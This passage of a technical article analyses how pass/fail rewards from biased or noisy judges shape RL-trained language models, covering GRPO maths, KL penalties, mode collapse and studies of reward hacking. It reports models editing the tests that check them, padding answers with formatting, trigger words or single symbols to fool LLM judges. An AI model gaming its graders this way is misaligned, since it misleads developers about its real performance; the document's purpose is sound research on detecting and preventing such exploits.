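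Li and colleagues looked for the reason in 392 problems for which the policy's group contained no fully correct program. They applied one small partial-credit update and measured whether a known correct solution became more likely. On average its likelihood barely changed, because some programs in the group raised it and others lowered it. In one case, a program that multiplied enormous integers passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, while a program closer to the right method failed all of them because of a small error. In 57% of the problems, the update rewarded at least one program with a fundamentally wrong approach and penalised at least one that needed only a small fix.

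Partial credit can still help when the policy never passes. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used it to warm up a model on programming tasks that the model had never solved, then switched to an all-or-nothing reward. The model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 more steps before its success rate rose quickly. But in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025), neither finer-grained rewards nor incentives for varied answers helped a model that never produced a correct answer on a graph-search task. Adding easier examples did help, because the model could learn from them and later solve the hard ones.

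### Why a flat curve says little about the judge

A rare exploit is hard to learn for the same reason as a rare good answer. If the policy almost never writes the exploit, training almost never rewards it. This protects the judge, but the protection can end abruptly, as in the example of the policy that can write only two explanations.

When that policy's pass rate p is small, its slope with respect to θ, p(1 − p), is about p. With groups of eight and a learning rate η, an average GRPO step moves θ by about √7 ηp, which changes p by

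$$\Delta p \approx \sqrt{7}\,\eta\, p^2$$

When p doubles, its growth per step quadruples. Going from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000 takes about as many steps as going from one in 5,000 to one in ten. The pass rate therefore looks flat for a long time and then rises sharply. The calculation is the same whether the passing response is a good explanation or an exploit. In a real run, the timing of the first few passes depends on chance.

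Even a rare exploit can appear many times in a large training run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, with 512 responses sampled per step. An exploit that appeared once in 100,000 responses would turn up about every 195 steps, or some 50 times over the run. If the other 15 responses in its group of 16 all failed, the exploit would receive an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. Its advantage would be zero if the others all passed, so a rare exploit is reinforced most on prompts that the policy usually fails.

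Researchers have observed the same plateau and jump on honest tasks. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes hard maths prompts that stay unsolved for many steps and then suddenly become solvable, and notes that one cannot tell from a run of zero rewards which prompts are close to being solved. The policy may be changing in the meantime, because updates from easier problems keep improving the internal features that harder ones need, according to *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026).

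Experiments with deliberate loopholes suggest that exploits can follow this pattern too. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models number puzzles and let them edit the program that tested their answers. The main reward was 1 if the test passed. Six of eight models never learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned models on example solutions, of which about 1.2% cheated. Cheating was still close to zero when reinforcement learning began, but it later peaked at 80–90% of responses in two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Llama3.1-8B still did not cheat, and its first few steps could not have been distinguished from those of the other two.

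The starting frequency of exploits only imperfectly predicts how soon they will become common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with loopholes and noted the first step at which at least half of the responses exploited one. Policies that started with more exploits sometimes took longer to reach that point, and repeated runs with the same settings reached it at different times. Sampling more responses per prompt, the usual remedy for all-fail groups, could make this happen sooner because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit. The paper also found that reinforcing an exploit on one prompt could make it more common on others, so training on other prompts can still change how the policy responds to a prompt whose groups all fail.

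The average pass rate can also be flat at an intermediate level. If the policy always passes 40% of the prompts and always fails the rest, the average stays at 40% and GRPO has nothing to learn from. Verma (2026) warns in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that developers can mistake this for convergence, and recommends logging the shares of all-pass and all-fail groups separately. These shares show whether training still has a signal, but not whether the policy is passing by exploiting the reward.

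When the pass rate is near 1, passing responses get little reinforcement, whether they are good explanations or exploits. If seven of eight responses pass, each of the seven gets an advantage of only about 0.38, and if all eight pass, each gets zero. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the reward depends only on the total acceptance rate. A policy that always passes therefore gains no reward by replacing exploits with good explanations, even if exploits make up a fifth of its output.

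## How does a judge's bias enter the pass rate?

A biased judge affects training by changing which responses pass. A simple model of the raw score shows how strongly a pass/fail reward pushes the policy towards the feature the judge favours, compared with training on the raw score.

### A score made of quality and style

Write the raw score of a response as

$$S = Q + bF$$

where Q is the quality of the response in points, F is the amount of some style feature, and b is the number of points the judge adds per unit of that feature. For the vaccine judge, F could measure formatting, with 0 for plain prose and 1 for an explanation full of headings and bullet points. An unbiased judge has b = 0.

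Suppose again that the policy's raw scores follow a normal distribution. Training can change the mean quality q and the mean amount of style f, but the spread s stays fixed. The mean raw score is then q + bf, and with a cutoff c the pass rate is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{q + bf - c}{s}\right)$$

The slopes of the pass rate with respect to q and f are

$$\left(\frac{\partial p}{\partial q},\ \frac{\partial p}{\partial f}\right) = \frac{1}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{q + bf - c}{s}\right) \times (1,\ b)$$

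where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The number in front of (1, b) is always positive. Training on the raw score instead would maximise q + bf, whose slopes are exactly (1, b). Both rewards therefore push the policy in the same direction. If b is 0.5, a unit of formatting counts half as much as a point of quality, with or without the cutoff. The cutoff changes the strength of the push but not its mix. GRPO does not change the mix either, because in large groups it multiplies the whole gradient for a prompt by one number.

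How much quality and style the policy acquires also depends on how easily its parameters can change each. If a small parameter change adds a lot of formatting but little quality, most of the gain under either reward will come from formatting.

### A bonus pays only when it flips a verdict

The same bias can raise the pass rate by very different amounts, depending on how often scores fall just below the cutoff. Suppose the judge adds 0.5 points for full formatting and the cutoff is 7. Formatting a plain explanation always raises its score by 0.5, but it changes the verdict only if the plain version scored between 6.5 and 7. The gain in pass rate is the probability that a score falls in that interval. The table shows this gain for a spread of 1.

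| Mean score without formatting | Pass rate without formatting | Pass rate with formatting | Gain in pass rate | Gain in raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0013 | 0.0062 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.067 | 0.044 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.092 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.017 | 0.5 |

Half a point of real quality would bring the same gains. At a mean of 4, formatting and a slightly better explanation both gain the policy almost nothing, so a small gain from style doesn't show that the reward resists bias.

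At a mean of 4, formatting adds little to the pass rate in absolute terms, but it makes a pass 4.6 times as likely. If half of the policy's explanations are formatted, the formatted ones make up 82% of the passes at a mean of 4, 58% at a mean of 7, and barely more than half at a mean of 9. A weak policy therefore learns from a few passes, most of which have bullet points. Those passes are also unusually good for that policy, which is why the overall mix of quality and style stays the same.

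### When the cutoff does change the mix

The result depends on a fixed spread. Suppose that each unit of formatting also adds k to the spread, perhaps because the judge reacts to formatting inconsistently. For a policy with mean score m, the pull towards style, relative to the pull towards quality, becomes

$$b + \frac{k\,(c - m)}{s}$$

With b = 0.5, k = 0.2 and s = 1, this is 0.9 at a mean of 5 and 0.1 at a mean of 9, while under the raw score it is 0.5 at both. The values differ because a wider spread raises the pass rate of a policy whose mean is below the cutoff and lowers it for one whose mean is above.

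The mix can also change if the bias differs between prompts. Suppose the judge adds a full point per unit of formatting on one prompt and nothing on another, and the policy changes its style and quality by the same amount on both. Under the raw score, a unit of formatting is worth half a point of quality on average. Under a pass/fail reward, it is worth 0.88 points if the policy scores at the cutoff on the biased prompt and two points above it on the fair one. If those positions are reversed, it is worth only 0.12. The cutoff therefore strengthens a bias on borderline prompts and weakens it on prompts that the policy nearly always passes.

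Slopes also describe only small changes. If formatting would raise a plain explanation's score from 6.6 to 7.1 and a thorough rewrite would raise it to 9.5, the rewrite gains about six times as much in raw score, but both earn the same pass/fail reward.

A feature can even spread when the judge has no bias towards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general rule for how any measurable trait changes during training. If an update multiplies the probability of each response by a factor ω, the average level of the trait changes by

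$$\Delta \bar{F} = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, F)$$

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, and it doesn't assume a bell curve. A trait becomes more common whenever the responses that gain probability tend to have it, whatever the reason. If the policy's better explanations already use more bullet points, rewarding only quality will also increase the number of bullet points.

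Soubki and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, not on whether it agreed with the suggestion. Across runs, the share of correct suggestions ranged from 10% to 90%. When at least half were correct, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The rule's estimates closely matched this change. With a biased judge, b therefore captures only part of the pressure towards a feature, because correlations in the policy's own output also contribute to that pressure.

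### The filtered model

The slopes describe single steps of training, not where it ends. Dymetman notes that every policy that always passes earns the same reward, so the reward alone cannot determine which of these policies training reaches.

A KL penalty can break this tie. Let a(y) be the starting model's probability of response y, and let A be its pass rate. The filtered model is the starting model restricted to passing responses:

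$$p_*(y) = \begin{cases} a(y)/A & \text{if } y \text{ passes} \\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ fails} \end{cases}$$

Dividing by A makes the probabilities add up to 1 and leaves the ratios between passing responses unchanged. Now take any policy q that always passes. For every response it can produce, a(y) equals A times p_*(y), so its divergence from the starting model splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, a) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_*) + \ln\frac{1}{A}$$

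The last term is the same for every policy that always passes, and the other term is zero only when q is the filtered model. The filtered model is therefore the always-passing policy closest to the starting policy.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) proved that the best policy under a KL penalty approaches the filtered model as the penalty weakens, assuming the policy can represent any probability distribution. Dymetman gives exact formulas for the best policy at each penalty strength. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β) and, as in Mroueh's analysis of GRPO, keeps the relative probabilities of passing responses unchanged.

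Suppose 2% of the starting model's vaccine explanations pass on merit, 3% are exploits, and the other 95% fail. The next table shows the best policy for several penalties, with the divergence in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Strength of penalty β | Pass rate | Honest passes | Exploits | Divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5% | 2% | 3% | 0 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 0.04 |
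| 0.2 | 89% | 35% | 53% | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 40% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Approaching 0 (filtered model) | 100% | 40% | 60% | ln 20 ≈ 3.0 |

Exploits make up 60% of the passes in every row, however weak the penalty.

The penalty even works slightly against honesty in this example. A policy that gives only the honest passes, in their original proportions, is ln 50, or about 3.9 nats, from the starting policy. It earns the same reward as the filtered model but has a larger penalty. A policy that gives only exploits is about 3.5 nats away, so it also scores higher on the objective than the honest policy. With β at 0.001, the filtered model scores only about 0.0009 higher than the honest policy, but nothing in the reward offsets that difference.

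The 3% in the example is the exploit's exposure. The starting model might write mediocre explanations with bullet points 6% of the time, and the judge might accept half of them. The calculation assumes that the judge always gives the same text the same verdict. If it instead accepted each of these explanations at random half the time, each would earn 0.5 on average, and as the penalty weakened, the model would eventually replace them with responses that always pass.

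Policies may drift towards the filtered model even without an explicit penalty. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that, at equal accuracy on a new task, reinforcement learning preserves more of the model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning does. The paper attributes this to training on the policy's own samples, which favours solutions with a low KL divergence from the starting model. This is an advantage when the judge is reliable, but when the judge is biased, the nearest solution includes the exploits.

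The same is true of methods that try to preserve variety. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a model to match the filtered model more directly, using proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Given many attempts, some versions of their method proved more theorems than any competing method. Lean rejects invalid proofs, so keeping every kind of passing proof is useful. With the vaccine judge, the same approach would aim for a policy whose outputs are 60% exploits.

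The filtered model also doesn't guarantee variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, with equal rewards and a weak penalty, even the best policy tends to concentrate its probability. Filtering preserves the relative probabilities of passing responses, so one that starts out a hundred times as likely as another stays that way.

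### Why the commoner response gains

Ordinary gradient steps need not preserve these ratios. Consider a policy with a separate logit for each possible response, where the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of its logit. The average REINFORCE update raises the logit of response i in proportion to

$$p_i\,(r_i - p)$$

where p_i is its probability, r_i its reward and p the pass rate. Two responses that always pass both have the advantage 1 − p, but the policy samples the commoner one more often and so reinforces it more. The difference between their logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which therefore changes at the rate

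$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2} = (p_1 - p_2)(1 - p)$$

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) proves a version of this formula for arbitrary rewards. A blog post by the research group Geodesic, *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, gives a short proof that when two responses earn equal rewards, the one that starts out more likely becomes increasingly likely relative to the other.

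Suppose the policy can give three responses: an exploit with probability 3%, an honest pass with probability 2% and a failing response with probability 95%. Solving the equations gives the following shares.

| Pass rate | Exploit's share of passes, gradient steps | Exploit's share of passes, KL-penalised optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 73% | 60% |
| 90% | 86% | 60% |
| 99% | 94.5% | 60% |

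GRPO with large groups follows the same path at a different speed. The exploit gains even faster if the failures are spread thinly over a huge number of responses. The policy then hardly ever samples the same failure twice, so each failing logit barely falls and the pass rate climbs more slowly. The exploit's share therefore has more time to grow, and reaches 94% by the time the pass rate is 50%.

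Sinha and colleagues call collapse onto a few outcomes inevitable. In this model the ratio grows without limit, but the factor 1 − p slows its growth as the pass rate approaches 1, so a real run can end with both responses still present.

The formula compares individual responses, so the more common kind does not always win. If the 3% of responses that are exploits were spread over 30 different texts and the 2% that are honest passes were all the same text, the honest text would win. In practice, it seems at least as likely that the exploits would be concentrated and the honest passes spread out, because good explanations can differ in many ways, while an exploit can be one short string, like the lone opening brace that Lyu, Zhao and Qin's judges accepted.

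Language models do not have a separate logit for each response, and reinforcing one response also changes the probability of similar ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups responses into modes, such as different ways of solving a problem, and gives each mode a logit. In its analysis of GRPO, the passing mode that starts out most common eventually takes over. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) provides some evidence that responses behave in groups. Huang, Xu and Li sorted a model's correct answers to MATH-500 problems by solution method and estimated that reinforcing one answer would raise the probability of answers using the same method much more than that of answers using different methods.

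Whether the more common passing response takes over also depends on the type of update. Rad and colleagues analyse an update that maximises the average advantage minus a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. This update multiplies the probability of every passing mode by the same factor, so the ratio of exploits to honest passes stays fixed. The takeover therefore results from how gradient steps on logits work and does not follow from the pass/fail reward alone.

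Chance can also affect which action a policy learns to favour. Geodesic simulated 20 training runs in which two equally rewarded actions began with the same probability. Different runs came to favour different actions, depending on which ones the policy sampled early. Larger batches and smaller learning rates reduced this variation. A developer who trains the same policy twice could therefore get mostly honest explanations from one run and mostly exploits from the other.

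Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group, which removes the advantage that common outcomes have. On a grid with several equally good destinations, ordinary GRPO concentrated on one, while the corrected version reached them all. In the example with one exploit and one honest pass, this correction would lead to an even split between them. That is better than the exploit taking over, but the correction doesn't account for which outcome is better.

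### When exploits pass more reliably

An honest attempt may fail because the task is hard, while an exploit may work every time. Geodesic modelled this with a faithful approach that succeeds 80% of the time and a hack that always succeeds. When the two were equally likely at the start, the policy learned the hack. When the hack was much rarer at the start, the policy learned the faithful approach first, but switched to the hack after enough further training.

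The formula for arbitrary rewards explains the switch. If p_f and p_h are the probabilities of the faithful approach and the hack, their ratio changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_f}{p_h} = p_f\,(0.8 - p) - p_h\,(1 - p)$$

Early on, the pass rate p is close to zero, so the faithful approach gains if the hack is less than 80% as common as it is. As the faithful approach takes over, p approaches 0.8 and the faithful approach loses its advantage. The hack still has an advantage of about 0.2, so it begins to gain, though slowly if it has become very rare. Geodesic warns that such toy models do not prove that language models behave this way.

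A KL penalty offers only limited protection against this difference in reliability. Huang and colleagues prove that if one strategy's average reward exceeds the others' by a large enough gap relative to β, the best policy puts nearly all its probability on that strategy. With a gap of 0.2 and a β of 0.04, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of the hack over the faithful approach by e⁵, or about 148. This assumes that the policy can only choose between the approaches. A policy that could also learn which faithful attempts succeed would narrow the gap.

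### When the model cannot represent the filtered model

The trained model may also be unable to match the filtered model. A language model writes one token, or piece of text, at a time, so it would have to adjust its choices at every token to keep the relative probabilities of all passing responses the same. Dymetman points out that repeating a single passing response is much easier, since the model only has to learn one sequence of tokens. When the penalty is weak, a policy with a slightly higher pass rate scores better on the objective, even if it has lost nearly all variety. A model that cannot match the filtered model therefore tends to collapse onto a few passing responses.

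Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last digits match, so nine of the 27 pass. The policy's choice of last digit depends only on the middle one, so it cannot represent the filtered model. With β at 0.2, the trained policy gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by repeating the previous digit. With β at 0.1, it gave 97% to 000 alone. The filtered model would have given about 49% to the six other passing sequences.

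The collapse also occurred when the policy could represent the filtered model, because the steep early rise in the pass rate pulled training towards a single sequence. Starting from a policy trained with a stronger penalty greatly reduced the problem. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction and doesn't guarantee that it holds for large models. If it does, the responses that survive will be those the model can produce most reliably, which would favour short, formulaic exploits over varied explanations.

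Large models lose some of their passing responses, though usually not most of them. Moving exactly to the filtered model would never make a question unsolvable if the starting model could sometimes solve it. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards, giving each one up to thousands of attempts per question. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, still solved 2,388 of the questions its starting model had solved, but it failed to solve 175 others and solved only 48 that the starting model had not.

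On a task that involved counting animals' legs, a related model answered 28% of questions correctly on a single attempt, up from 4% before training. With 1,024 attempts per question, the starting model solved 40% and the trained model 30%. These were benchmark questions, so some of the losses may reflect poor generalisation from the training prompts. The comparison also counted only correct answers, so it cannot show whether training preserves exploits better or worse than honest responses.

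## What happens when policies are trained against biased pass/fail judges?

How much harm a judge's mistakes do in training depends largely on whether they are random or systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls errors random if the judge fails correct responses at one fixed rate and passes incorrect ones at another, whatever the question or wording, and systematic if the errors depend on either. A judge of vaccine explanations that passes a random fifth of the bad ones will keep passing about a fifth throughout training. If it instead passes every bad explanation with bullet points, its false-positive rate rises as the policy uses bullet points more often.

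Gupta and Joshi compared 58 studies of faulty graders and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the evidence comes mostly from one family of models.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose the judge passes a share TPR of the good explanations (the true-positive rate) and a share FPR of the bad ones (the false-positive rate). If the policy writes a good explanation with probability p, its pass rate is

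$$q = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\,p$$

When the errors are random, both rates stay fixed and only p depends on the policy's parameters, so

$$\nabla_\theta\, q = (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%, the pass rate's slope is in the same direction as with a perfect judge, but 70% as steep. If the two rates are equal, the slope is zero. If the judge passes bad explanations more often than good ones, training makes the policy worse.

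Rad and colleagues derived the same rule for GRPO, where dividing by the standard deviation changes the speed of learning but not its direction. They tested it by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the test results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. The table gives the model's average accuracy over five runs per setting, after 1,410 steps.

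| TPR − FPR | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

False positives did more harm than false negatives when the judge's pass rates for correct and incorrect programs differed by the same 0.3. GRPO's standardisation may explain part of this. If every problem started with a true success rate of 12.8%, the judge that wrongly rejects would pass about 4% of programs and the judge that wrongly accepts would pass about 74%. GRPO gives the slope more weight when the pass rate is near 0 or 1, so with groups of eight the average update would be about 25% stronger under the rejecting judge.

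Rad and colleagues predict that every judge with a positive TPR − FPR eventually leads to the same accuracy, only at a different speed. Their noisier runs were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have caught up. A KL penalty would make some of the lost accuracy permanent. The policy then maximises (TPR − FPR) p minus β times the divergence, which has the same solution as a perfect judge with a penalty of β/(TPR − FPR). A difference of 0.5 therefore doubles the effective β, and in the earlier table, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the best policy's pass rate from 99.9% to 89%.

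Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that training can tolerate a good deal of random error. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, using the share of unit tests passed as the reward. Each time a prompt came up, they inverted the results for its whole group of responses with a fixed probability. Inverting a group reverses its advantages, so inverting 20% of groups leaves an average update 60% as large as the clean one. At rates up to 20%, the final score was within one percentage point of clean training, and at 30% it was about two points lower. The uncertainty is larger than these gaps. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better. Performance fell substantially at 40%.

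The difference between the two rates doesn't fully determine how errors affect training, even when the errors are random. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the results of individual responses instead of whole groups, a rate of only 10% lowered performance by about two points. Such flips change which responses in a group look better than others. The effect also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although the rule predicts only slower learning.

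Plesner and colleagues then replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score rose from 0.49 to 0.87, close to the 0.90 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.70 after about 40 steps and then fell to 0.65, while the reward from the judge kept rising. The paper reports one run per judge and doesn't identify what the policy exploited. But random errors cannot easily produce this pattern, because with random errors the judge's pass rate would rise and fall with the true success rate.

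### Errors a policy can learn to trigger

With systematic errors, the judge's error rates also depend on the policy, and the slope of the pass rate has two more terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\, q = (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\,\nabla_\theta\, p \;+\; (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{FPR} \;+\; p\,\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{TPR}$$

The middle term rewards the policy for making its bad responses more likely to pass, and it is largest when most responses are bad. The last term rewards the policy for presenting good responses in a form the judge passes.

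Egashira and colleagues measured the effect of such errors by adding them to an otherwise perfect checker. They used a variant of GRPO to train two models to add and subtract long decimal numbers. In some runs the checker made random errors, and in others it followed a faulty rule, such as accepting any response that contained a certain word. The next table shows how often the trained models answered new problems correctly.

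| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
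| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Judges that accepted half of all wrong answers at random did far less damage than judges that accepted wrong answers containing a particular word, even though few wrong answers contained that word at the start. Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern with a 32-billion-parameter model and when they repeated the main runs with three random seeds.

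The two trigger words led to different failures because the policies learned a different way of responding with each one. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Soon almost every response passed, so the responses within each group got the same verdict and learning stopped at a mediocre level. Policies rewarded for "python" wrote imitation computer code followed by a made-up output, and so unlearned arithmetic.

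Egashira and colleagues summarise this with a quantity they call conditional advantage. For a trigger t, let S_t be the set of sampled responses that contain it. The conditional advantage is the average advantage these responses would get from a perfect checker:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^{*}(y)$$

A positive conditional advantage means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than average. Its ability to predict training outcomes was tested by training OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time using a different three-word phrase as the trigger. One phrase appeared in 12.1% of the model's initial responses and had a conditional advantage of 0.27. With that trigger, accuracy levelled off at 68%. Another phrase was about equally common but had a conditional advantage of −0.13, and the policy ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering, with an accuracy of 2%.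 A rarer phrase with a conditional advantage of −0.14 did no damage, because learning to answer correctly made the phrase disappear before the policy could exploit it.

A judge's initial error rate was a poor guide to how well policies trained against it would do. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the policies trained against it did worse, apparently because they learned to overestimate or underestimate. An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that rewarded the word had no effect on it, although it had ruined the other two models.

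The trigger's reliability also matters. When the checker rewarded the "python" trigger only half the time, the policy did not exploit it and learned almost normally, probably because honest answers earn more reward on average than the trigger once they pass more than half the time.

Policies also learn to avoid systematic false negatives. When a checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model began answering in Chinese after a delay. OLMo3-7B found a way to fool the language detector.

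Using a perfect checker on every tenth step recovered most of the accuracy lost to the milder errors, but preventing the "python" collapse required one on every second step. In most cases the policy still wrote the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both checkers.

### A judge that favoured formatting

Egashira and colleagues introduced errors deliberately, whereas Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found a natural one by accident while training models to decline unanswerable questions. Su trained each of four starting models with four mixtures of rewards, for 16 runs in all. In the run that went wrong, Su used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o, given a long prompt with worked examples, compared each response with a reference answer and graded it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The reward was 1 for "correct"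 and 0 for the other two grades.

Su also tested the policy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that never appeared in training, again with GPT-4o as the judge. For about 400 steps, GPT-4o accepted around 5% of the answers, but within a few hundred more steps it accepted about 95%. On HotpotQA, the share rose from about 30% to about 95% over the same period. A small model could hardly have learned so many new facts by training on other questions.

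To check, Su took a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training and searched each response for the reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the responses, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Before training, GPT-4o had accepted 5.3%, and 8.0% had contained the reference answer. This crude test can miss a correct paraphrase, but that could not account for such a change. The post does not explain why GPT-4o accepted so much less of this sample than the training curve suggests.

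The policy had learned to write longer responses full of headings, bold text and bullet points. On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented section of background information.

Su then had GPT-4o grade the same SimpleQA responses five times to check whether its verdicts were erratic. The acceptance rate stayed between 32% and 34%, and at least 95% of the responses got the same verdict every time. The errors were therefore almost entirely systematic, so the policy could learn to exploit them.

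In another test, GPT-4o rewrote existing responses with headings and bullets, with instructions not to change the answer, and then graded the new versions.

| Responses | Accepted before reformatting | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% |
| Exploiting policy, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B before training, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% |
| Exploiting policy, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% |

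Formatting alone thus tripled the untrained model's acceptance rate on SimpleQA, unless GPT-4o added correct facts as it rewrote the responses. Su gives no reference-match figures for the rewritten versions. The 12-point gain is less than half of the 26-point gap between the untrained model and the exploiting policy, so the policy had probably also learned more specific patterns that made the judge more likely to accept a response, such as the invented background sections.

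This real judge showed the same kind of bias as the extra point for bullet points in the vaccine example, and converting its grades to 1 and 0 did not keep that bias out of the reward. The long plateau and sudden rise also match how a rare exploit grows under GRPO, though Su did not track how often the early policy used the winning style.

The reward hacking happened in only one of 16 runs. The same reward had no such effect on the three other models, and Qwen3-4B behaved normally when mathematics was part of the reward. Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt and saw no more reward hacking in many further runs. This is weak evidence that the new prompt helped, because if one run in 16 normally goes wrong, 20 runs would still all be clean by luck more than a quarter of the time.

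### Judges that accept an answer with no content

Some judges pass responses that don't attempt the question. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that a single symbol, or a stock phrase that normally introduces reasoning, is often enough to get a pass. Gupta and Joshi report that these responses had average false-positive rates of 80.6% with Llama-3-70B as the judge, 66.8% with Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% with GPT-4o. When a policy trained against a susceptible judge, 94.26% of its outputs became just one of these stock phrases.

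Whether a policy finds such a weakness can depend on chance. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu trained policies on competition mathematics against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. According to Gupta and Joshi, five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs and within about 170 steps. Fine-tuning the judge on known exploits prevented the collapses. It also cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42, but a new search still found inputs that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

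A more accurate judge is not necessarily safer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with a two-stage grader. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, and a language model reconsidered the answers the checker rejected. When the second stage was a 1.5-billion-parameter model with no special training, the policy averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with rules alone.

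The researchers then fine-tuned this model to check answers. On a fixed set of responses, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%, but it was worse as a source of rewards. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply while the policy's scores from GPT-4o, which graded it independently, fell steeply. The policy had started to answer with single symbols or long gibberish. The policy's best score before the collapse was 55.6%.

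A verifier that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning was much more robust. Its rewards stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit because an answer can influence that reasoning. In their tests of known tricks, all the judges that wrote out their reasoning were vulnerable to some degree. Even the model that had not been exploited during training before it was fine-tuned accepted 23.6% of answers made only of symbols, compared with 29.5% after fine-tuning. They guessed that their policy had been too weak to find the exploit.

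### Which exploit comes first

Lyu and colleagues offer a more precise answer. A policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it, so they multiply the two rates:

$$\text{exposure} = P(\text{policy writes the exploit}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

Each training step used 256 responses. If a policy writes an exploit 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, each of the first steps will contain about six rewarded exploits.

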